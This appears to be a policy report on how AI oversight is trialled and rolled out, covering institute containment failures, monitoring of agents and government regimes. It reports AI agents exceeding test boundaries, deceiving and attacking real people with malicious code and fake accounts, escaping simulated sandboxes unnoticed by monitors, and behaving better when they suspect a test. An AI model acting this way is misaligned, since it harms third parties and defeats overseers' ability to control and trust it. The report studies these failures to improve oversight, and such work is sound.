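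OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had reported models going beyond the boundaries of their tests. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing company Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber tests securely. Several organisations had relied on similar assumptions about what models would do, so how common a practice was gave little evidence that it was safe.

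### What the institute changed

UK AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made them by 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. The table adds a way to check whether each change works.

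| Change | How a trial could check it |
|---|---|
| Tighter network controls, with a reason required for any internet access | Try to reach forbidden addresses from inside the test |
| Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run | Have a scripted agent break the rules at random times, and count how often the monitor reacts |
| Test designs that assume an agent may exceed its task, with checks that the task is solvable | Have someone outside the design team solve the task by the intended route |

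The institute published these conditions before restarting, which gave it something close to a stage gate. But the conditions only listed changes to make. The institute could have added a performance target, such as catching 19 of 20 scripted violations within a minute.

It would have to repeat such a check as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of the institute's experiments, in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without an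 alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. When those are included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, the institute could approve a monitor after testing it with one model and find it much less effective with the next. Its judgement about internet access went out of date in the same way.

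### The October follow-up

The institute also investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run from just before the model submitted its malicious code, replacing the internet with a simulator. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

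Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet after only about four edits, it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack was harmful and out of scope.

The experiment suggests that testing protocols that rely on questioning a model can miss problems in how it acts. Such a test might have passed Mythos 5 because the model gave the right answers. Six of the seven models showed a gap between what they said and what they did, although its size depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

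The institute has an interest in blaming the model, since a badly aligned model would embarrass it less than a badly designed test. Its report acknowledges both faults. Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, published its own analysis. The institute is also sharing the records with METR for an independent review, which should be a useful check, though METR receives some money from the institute.

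### Did the trial work or fail?

The July runs worked as a test of the models. They revealed sustained deception of real people, which the institute had never seen before, and it published its findings within about a week. The runs also tested the protocol, but only by accident. Nobody had set out to learn whether the containment would hold or decided what would count as a failure, and people who had never agreed to take part bore some of the risk.

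The small scale limited the number of runs that could go wrong, but not how much harm one run could do. If the institute had done 12 runs instead of 122, it could have expected one run with unsanctioned actions instead of ten, but that one could have been the attack on the software project. Small trials protect well when damage grows with the number of cases, as it mostly does with factory audits, but an agent with open internet access can do serious damage in its first run.

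Much of the protection was luck. The maintainer was careful, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code opened it in an isolated environment. The institute concedes that the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The same protocol could have produced a much worse result if the maintainer had been tired.

A small, properly contained trial would probably have found the problem. If each Mythos 5 run had a 9-in-43 chance of including an unsanctioned action, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing at least one (1 − (34/43)^10). The true figure is probably lower because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Letting the runs share the open internet was another fault in the design, because 43 runs that can influence one another provide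 less evidence than 43 independent ones.

The institute now does some of this testing entirely in simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which AI models simulated the outside world, so that no action could affect anyone. The institute found before GPT-6 Astra's public release that it attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Testing this way is much safer, and it provides the same kind of information as long as the model behaves in the simulation as it would outside.

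### Running the same test in several countries

A testing body can also look for faults by asking another team to run the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has organised joint exercises for this purpose. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union.

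The July 2025 joint exercise covered AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they act over many steps. Members worked on tests of whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity threats. The exercise aimed to improve the testing methods, so a disagreement between teams was useful in itself.

Teams can get different results from the same model and tasks because testing an agent involves many small choices. One is how much computing power the agent may use before the testers stop it. UK AISI has found that raising this limit changes a model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be improving.

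Suppose two institutes give the same agent 40 tasks. One stops each attempt after an hour and records 12 successes, while the other allows ten hours and records 20. If they publish only the scores, they will seem to disagree about how dangerous the model is. If each repeats the test with the other's time limit and gets the other's original score, they have found a gap in the protocol, which should have specified the limit. If the scores don't match, they can check for other differences, such as the prompt or how they grade partial successes.

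In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which should make results easier to compare. But shared methods can also spread mistakes. If every institute had given its agents open internet access, as was standard for cyber tests at UK AISI, their results might have agreed perfectly, but the fault would have remained. In some joint exercises, teams should therefore design the containment separately and then try to find holes in each other's designs.

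### The tester's own security

METR had two security incidents in 2026, a stolen access key in March and an exposed database in May. Both came from faults that its normal procedures had missed. An AI-written application running on a researcher's personal cloud server leaked the key. METR missed the theft at first partly because its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that exceeded its limits.

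In May, an outsider warned METR that attackers were targeting it, and METR shut down nearly all its public services. A few days later it switched the faulty database service back on without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR paid them a reward. METR's earlier controls had helped it obtain a SOC 2 Type I certificate, but this type of certificate covers the design of an organisation's controls at one moment, not how well they work over time.

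METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added spending alerts and a security review for applications that researchers put online. It could test these changes before another attack by having a staff member use a harmless access key in a suspicious way and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

Attacks were hard to recognise at both METR and UK AISI because heavy and erratic use was normal at METR and UK AISI was running agents assigned to hack. Alerts designed for an ordinary office will either go off constantly in such places or miss too much. METR says it has worked on removing false alerts as well as adding new alerts.

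### When the model suspects a test

Better containment can make a test less convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July attack because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. This kind of evaluation awareness is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Analysts at the Houston crime laboratory, by contrast, recognised fewer than 6% of the disguised tests they completed.

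Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 cases of a test, and suspects it is being tested in all but 20 of them. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only those 20 cases count, and the limit rises to about 14%. The test and the score look the same in both situations.

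Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and may behave well anyway. It can also suspect a test without writing this down, so in some of the 20 cases it might also have behaved well because it suspected one.

Testers therefore need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, not just how common it is. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 includes little about this. Anthropic reported that awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but cheema objects that readers can't tell from the 43% whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% can't be compared directly with the institute's 96%, which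 measures something different.

This gap has already made one result hard to interpret. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the institute's reconstruction of the July incident, but its written reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness made the newer models behave better. They could narrow the disagreement by running the same scenario at several levels of realism. If Opus 5.5 attacked more often as the scenario became more convincing, awareness would be the better explanation.

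A model that attacks a simulated person in a test, after correctly noting that the person is simulated, might also attack real people it mistakes for simulated ones. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They add that some models say this even during ordinary use, when the people they are dealing with are real.

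## Have governments used staged rollouts to learn?

Governments have mostly introduced AI oversight in steps without checking whether one step worked before taking the next. How much a rollout can teach depends partly on what people measured at each step, who judged the results, and what changed before the next step. The British, American and European rollouts mainly followed scheduled dates and political decisions. Singapore ran a small pilot and used its lessons before going further. Utah's trial of an AI doctor that prescribes acne treatments comes closest to having stage gates.

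### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, so issuing new ones is a further step.

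Suppose the AI gets 1% of its decisions seriously wrong, for example by choosing a treatment that the patient is allergic to. By the detection formula, there is a 37% chance that the 100 cases in the first step would contain no such error (0.99^100), and a less than 1% chance that the full 500 would contain none (0.99^500). The first step is therefore too short to rule out a 1% error rate, but long enough to expose a much worse system. An AI that got 5% of its decisions seriously wrong would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 cases without such an error.

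These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. A physician who notices only half of them would find none in 500 cases about 8% of the time. Someone who has just approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next one very carefully. Planting a few bad prescriptions in the queue would show how carefully the physician is reading.

Errors can also harm more patients at each step. In the first, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, at an error rate of 1%, about four of the 400 patients would receive the wrong treatment before anyone looked. In the third, suppose the AI sees 1,000 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them. At the same error rate, ten patients a week would get the wrong treatment, and each weekly sample would have only an 18% chance of including one of them. Reaching a 90% chance would take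 12 weeks, and by then the AI would have made seriously wrong decisions for about 120 patients.

That would matter less if the AI never changed, because the first 500 cases would probably have revealed the problem. But the company may update its model after the 500th patient, and a small weekly sample would be slow to show that an update had made the model worse. Utah could deal with this by restarting the count after every major update.

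Utah's steps compare well with most of the government schemes below. Someone checks the AI's actual decisions, and the amount of checking depends on how many decisions it has made. However, the patient count only determines when the state looks at the results, not which results are good enough. Under a rule that allowed at most one serious error in the first 100 cases, an AI with a 5% error rate would advance only about 4% of the time. Without a rule like that, the 100th patient works much like a date rather than a stage gate.

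### Britain's institute: more skill, the same powers

Since 2023 the UK's AI Security Institute has gained staff, expertise and influence, but no legal powers. The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. In November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

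Officials reported progress, but they mostly measured what had gone into the new body. In its second progress report, in October 2023, the taskforce put its researchers' combined experience of frontier AI at 150 years, up from 50 in the first report. This was decent evidence of competence, but a very experienced team can still miss a dangerous ability in a model. The government also worked to the summit's schedule. It made the taskforce permanent about six months after announcing it, before there was much of a testing record to judge.

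In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit Britain's AI institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and report that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. The institute is clearly useful, but we can't tell what share of vulnerabilities it catches without also knowing how many it missed.

The institute's weak point turned out to be its early access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted. Officials could have found this weakness years earlier in a tabletop exercise by asking what the institute would do if a foreign government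 told companies to stop sharing their models.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and the institute is not a regulator. It has no statutory right to see a model, and the committee also found a lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

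That last gap is in the decision link, and three years of voluntary testing could not have closed it. The company can still release a model that the institute concludes is too dangerous. More testers and better tests would make the institute's conclusions more reliable but would not give it the power to block a release.

Ministers had good reasons to start the institute without powers. The government employed hardly any frontier AI researchers at the beginning of 2023, and giving a body the power to halt releases when it couldn't test models would have been worse than letting it test models without that power. Voluntary access also let the institute find out what its tests could do before anyone's product depended on them. The mistake was not saying what the institute would have to achieve, or what would have to go wrong, before Parliament considered giving it powers.

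As a result, recent incidents have prompted much of the rethinking that planned reviews might have prompted. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in September about cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including the institute's own in July. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. In October the Cabinet Office went a little further in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), saying that the government would look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

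Reporting near misses would help the government learn, because near misses are much more common than disasters. If one near miss in 50 would have become a serious incident with slightly worse luck, an authority that receives reports of 100 near misses has far more to study than one that waits for two serious incidents.

The institute's directors added to the pressure at the end of November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs on 30 November and set out four principles, which he called the start of a conversation. One was independent verification by experts who might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*,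 published by Byrne (2026), the MP who chairs the business committee. The principles give the institute no new powers, so in early December it is still a research organisation inside a government department, working with whatever the companies agree to share.

### America's institute and the 30-day window

The American institute began similarly, then changed direction after an election. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests of a model from each company.

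In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with an emphasis on national security and foreign AI systems. Lutnick presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. A new government is entitled to change policy, but this change did not come from anything the institute had learned about how well its tests worked.

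A year later, the administration set up a wider system for testing models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order lists NIST only as a body to consult, despite its experience with testing agreements.

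Companies take part voluntarily. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", but the final order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

The most important number in the order is how long the government gets with a model. The draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

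Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the testers do with them. An automated set of hacking tasks may take only a few days to run. Reviewing a company's whole case for a model's safety takes longer. In spring 2026, METR needed nine weeks to review one part of an Anthropic risk report. Officials could have timed three or four trial reviews before June and used the results to choose the number of days, but the cut from 90 to 30 looks more like the result of bargaining.

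The government then used a much stronger power before the new system existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The order's deadline for deciding which models to test was still seven weeks away. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days.

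This episode showed that the government could stop a model, which has not yet been shown of the British institute. But the government went straight to the most drastic measure, and Rasser argues for steps between that and doing nothing. In a staged rollout, officials might first have practised asking a company to limit one feature or one group of users, and timed how long the company took to comply, rather than cutting off every customer in the world on their first attempt.

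Outsiders have little chance of learning from what happened next, because the administration had not published its testing framework by mid-October. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a commentator's blog post, reports that the administration finished the framework and went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner considers the result a licensing system in practice, partly because OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

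The hacking tasks should stay secret, but every quarter the administration could safely publish the number of models tested, the average length of a test and the number of times a company refused to take part.

### The White House Accord: auditors first, standards later

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have four layers of oversight, consisting of internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them too, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

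Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms similarly and adds that the companies were to press ahead and project optimism.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan lists what they agreed:

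| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | To adopt basic standards for the controls, and to try to convene independent directors who will check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The deadlines are close together and in an awkward order. A company has four weeks to hire an auditor, but another month to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The board committee is due to review compliance by the end of January, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The committee could therefore complete its review on time without any findings from the auditor.

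The standards are also internal. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Suppose one company requires staff to investigate every alert about a model's behaviour within an hour, and another requires them to look at a tenth of the alerts each month. Both companies' auditors could truthfully report that their client meets its own standard. Shared standards would help, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop them, but the December commitments include no date for that.

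The companies could still turn 31 January into something like a stage gate. They could ask each auditor to test one control before the board meets, for instance by having a scripted agent break a rule and checking whether the company's monitoring detects it. The board committee could decide beforehand which result would lead it to restrict internal use of the company's newest model, and then discuss the actual result.

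The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so there is little time to see whether the auditors have found anything.

The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and Emil Michael, one of the leaders, will build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

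### Europe's timetable

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start on different dates over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of these duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

| Step | Original date | Date agreed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
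| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox available in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

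For frontier developers, the important gap is the year between when their duties began and when they could be fined. During that year, the European AI Office could read companies' documents, ask for better ones and learn which questions produced useful answers. This was a sensible way to give a new regulator practice. But fines became available on 2 August 2026 regardless of what the office had learned, and the law did not require anyone to check first whether its staff could tell a good safety document from a bad one.

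The high-risk duties were delayed because much of the preparation was late. Committees at the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and many member states had missed an August 2025 deadline for naming supervisory authorities. The Commission had ruled out a pause as recently as July 2025, after a group of large European companies asked for one.

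The Commission's proposal in November contained something close to a stage gate. The high-risk duties would start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states removed the condition and kept the final dates, mainly for certainty.

The condition would have measured whether companies had the tools to comply, but nobody would have had to show that the authorities could detect a company that did not comply. New York's enforcement of its hiring law failed at this kind of detection, and the AI Act classifies the same kind of hiring software as high-risk.

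The EU's sandboxes have a better mechanism for learning. When a company leaves a sandbox, the national authority must write a report on what happened and what it learned. The authority must also send the AI Office annual reports with lessons and recommendations, including any suggested changes to the AI Act.

The timing undermines this. Under the original plan, the sandboxes were due on the same day as the main high-risk duties, so their lessons would have come too late to affect how those duties began. Under the new plan, the sandboxes are due four months before the duties. But a country's first annual report is due a year after its sandbox opens, so if a country opens one on the last permitted day, its first report is due in August 2028, eight months after the duties start.

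Spain moved faster. It chose 12 high-risk systems for its own sandbox in April 2025 and used the experience to write practical guides for companies. This helps companies understand the rules, but it doesn't test Spain's inspectors.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore began with a small trial of AI testing, without committing to make testing a legal requirement later. In February 2025, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit the authority set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers examined real applications in fields such as finance and health care, not the underlying frontier models.

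In May, the organisers published what they had learned. Testers had often found it hard to decide which risks to test for, since a chatbot for bank customers and a tool that summarises medical records can fail in very different ways. Suitable test data seldom existed, so testers had to create it. Checking only an application's final answers could miss mistakes in earlier steps. Many testers used another AI model to grade results, which saved time but required people to check the grades.

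A pilot should expose flaws like these, and the organisers acted on them. They drafted a starter kit for testing applications, and in July 2025 they opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continued to match companies with testers and added newer risks, such as those from AI agents. Despite its name, it is closer to an ongoing voluntary pilot than to a regulatory sandbox, because its main purpose is to improve testing rather than relax rules.

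The pilot had no published pass mark, so it did not have a stage gate in the strict sense. It also could not show how many problems the testers missed. The organisers could have estimated that number by planting known faults or by giving the same application to two of the 16 testers. The organisers wanted a market for AI testing to grow, so they had some interest in a positive verdict.

Even so, the organisers took the right steps in the right order when they ran the trial, wrote down the problems, and then designed the next step with those problems in mind. They could do this within half a year because no company's legal duties depended on the outcome. An audit regime with penalties would need more time and a more demanding test.

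### Gates, dates and the case for deadlines

A simple way to recognise a stage gate is to ask what would have happened after a bad result.

| Rollout | What triggers the next step | Would a bad result stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's acne pilot | The 100th and 500th patients | Only with a limit on errors as well |
| UK institute | Decisions by ministers | No criterion says so |
| US testing before release | An order from the president, with a 60-day deadline | No |
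| White House Accord | Dates in December and January | No |
| EU AI Act | Dates in law | Only if legislators change the law |
| Singapore's pilot | The organisers' decision after their report | It could have, as they had promised no duty |

None of these rollouts had clear, published criteria that an oversight body had to meet before the next stage. The closest example in AI oversight is from the UK institute itself. After the incident in July, it named the changes it would make before resuming its riskiest cyber tests.

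There is nevertheless a good case for fixed dates. A company that has to hire compliance staff, change its software and find an auditor needs to know when the duty begins. If the start depends on a regulator's judgement, many companies will reasonably wait. Dates also put pressure on governments. The EU's deadline for naming supervisors revealed which countries were not ready, which would otherwise have been much harder to see. The White House Accord went nine weeks without dates, and six companies are supposed to have hired auditors within a month of getting them.

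Gates can also be abused, because whoever controls the condition can control when a duty starts. Companies have many representatives on the committees that write Europe's technical standards, and if a duty began only when those standards were finished, slow work would postpone it. A government that disliked a duty could also keep declaring that the regulator was not ready. People would go without protection while officials tried to perfect the test.

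But dates provide less certainty than they seem to. A company that spent heavily to be ready for Europe's high-risk duties in August 2026 got no reward for it, while one that bet on a delay gained 16 months. After one postponement, more companies will bet on another. Setting a date also doesn't make a regulator competent. If inspectors can find only 30% of serious faults the day before the duties take effect on 2 December 2027, they will probably not find many more once the duties apply.

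Governments can combine a fixed deadline for companies with a test that the overseer must pass. Europe could keep December 2027 as the deadline for duties on high-risk AI systems, and have each national authority examine 20 files with planted faults by that summer. An authority that missed too many faults would borrow inspectors from another country until it passed a retest. Companies would have the same deadline whether or not the authority passed, so neither they nor the authority would gain from a failed test.

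## Does a good result in a small trial predict performance when stakes are high?

A good result in a small trial predicts performance under high stakes only weakly, though more reliably for some parts of oversight than for others. Auditors who can interpret a model's logs in a trial can probably still do so when a product launch depends on their findings. But the launch gives the company a reason to withhold records and the auditors a reason to soften their conclusions. The transfer problem is that the public needs to know how people will perform under different incentives from those in the trial.

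### Why a pass may not carry over

The argument against relying on small trials has five premises: companies that volunteer differ from those that refuse, companies behave well while someone is watching, a trial's findings have few consequences for them, evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill, and models change before anyone uses the results. Some of these premises have much stronger evidence than others.

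Self-selection is well documented outside AI. Five of the 16 chicken plants that volunteered for the USDA's inspection pilot left after a contractor measured their performance, so the results described only the plants that stayed. In AI, METR's four-company assessment did not cover xAI or any Chinese developer, and a participant could have dropped out without readers knowing. Nobody has measured how much AI companies that volunteer differ from the rest, because that would require access to the companies that refuse.

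PIP is the clearest case of a company behaving well for visitors, since its staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. Nobody has caught a frontier AI developer doing anything similar, so for AI companies this premise rests on analogy. The evidence for AI models is direct, and it goes beyond evaluation awareness. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model thought it was talking to. Models tended to reason longer and more critically, and to answer more cautiously, when they thought the user worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. But newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user, so evaluators inside a company might unknowingly see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

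There is strong evidence that people act differently when a finding is expensive. Some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it, and Boeing's certifying staff reported undue pressure while the company rushed to finish the 737 MAX. AI evaluations have not yet been tested in this way, since nobody has seen METR tell Anthropic to shelve a finished model.

The best evidence on how auditors are affected by depending on a client's goodwill comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more pollution at factories that could not choose or pay them. However, the trial changed other rules at the same time. In AI the evidence is mostly testimony. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they have to be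 careful "because we want them to let us back in".

Working inside the company could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Yet Chiodo also argues that, to be effective, auditors need access to people more than to documents, because an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

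For AI, the premise with the most direct support is that models change. On 5 November, METR published a review of Anthropic's work on automated research that judged the company's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it nearly doubles in that time. Changes in models have already surprised the UK institute twice, once over internet access for agents and once over a monitor that worked much better on earlier models.

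These premises matter most for access, independence and the decision to act, because people's motives affect all three. They matter less for competence, since Gujarat's auditors were competent even while they were making up numbers.

### Making the trial harder

Organisers can remove some of these weaknesses by making trials less comfortable, for example with unannounced visits that leave no time to prepare. Chiodo similarly recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary interactions doesn't help testers anticipate new problems. That seems right, but it is a reason to use invented tasks as well as sampling, because records of past use only show how the model handled the tasks it was given.

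Organisers can also use harmless seeded faults to raise the stakes for auditors without putting the public at risk. In its second year, the Gujarat trial tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. An AI trial could go further and make a firm's place on a list of approved auditors depend on how many seeded faults it finds.

Hostile role-players can test for tricks that the organisers have not thought of. METR said in October that a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). To test an auditor rather than a company's defences, organisers could hire former AI company staff to play a dishonest developer, give them a realistic set of internal records containing one serious incident, and pay them a bonus if the auditors miss it. The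 role-players would still have only a bonus at stake, which is less than PIP's managers had, since they risked losing the company and going to prison.

Participants' unwillingness is the hardest high-stakes condition to reproduce in a small trial. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two DeepSeek models in early 2025, done without the company's involvement. Evaluators can test publicly available models without a company's cooperation, but to examine an unwilling company's internal models or records, they need a law or a regulator that can compel it.

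The Gujarat trial had both, and it is the best answer to the pessimistic argument. The law required factories to follow the new rules, although some filed no audit. The regulator could shut factories down, and the auditors' livelihoods were at stake. Because the trial was close to ordinary operation, its result is a much better guide to how the reform would work elsewhere in Gujarat than any test with volunteers.

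Models keep changing even after a harder trial, but organisers can decide in advance when a result expires. UK AISI has suggested testing again when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer adds significant features such as web search, and when outside research might unlock new abilities. Some findings should last longer than others. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. If an auditor finds that nobody at the company reads the monitoring alerts at weekends, a new model won't make that finding out of date.

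### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

If a trial is easier than the real job, a body that fails the trial will probably fail the real job too, but one that passes could still succeed or fail at it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming a 50% chance before the trial that the body would be reliable under pressure.

| Trial | A reliable body passes | An unreliable body passes | Chance the body is reliable after a pass | Chance the body is reliable after a failure |
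|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% of the time | 80% of the time | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 80% | 20% |

Passing the easy trial raises the chance that a body is reliable from 50% to only 54%, because most unreliable bodies pass too. Passing the hard trial raises it to 80%. Failing either trial lowers the chance to 20%, but 80% of unreliable bodies fail the hard trial, compared with only 20% for the easy one.

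Repeating the easy trial helps less than it seems to. If the results were independent, ten passes would raise the chance that the auditor is reliable to about 85%. But an auditor who yields to pressure only when a contract is at stake will pass all ten, because none of them involves that pressure. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times in ten years, but the visits were all of the same kind, so together they were not much more informative than a single visit.

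Repeating the hard trial gives an unreliable body more chances to pass by luck. A body with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8^5). Organisers who let a body try again should therefore use new cases and publish every attempt.

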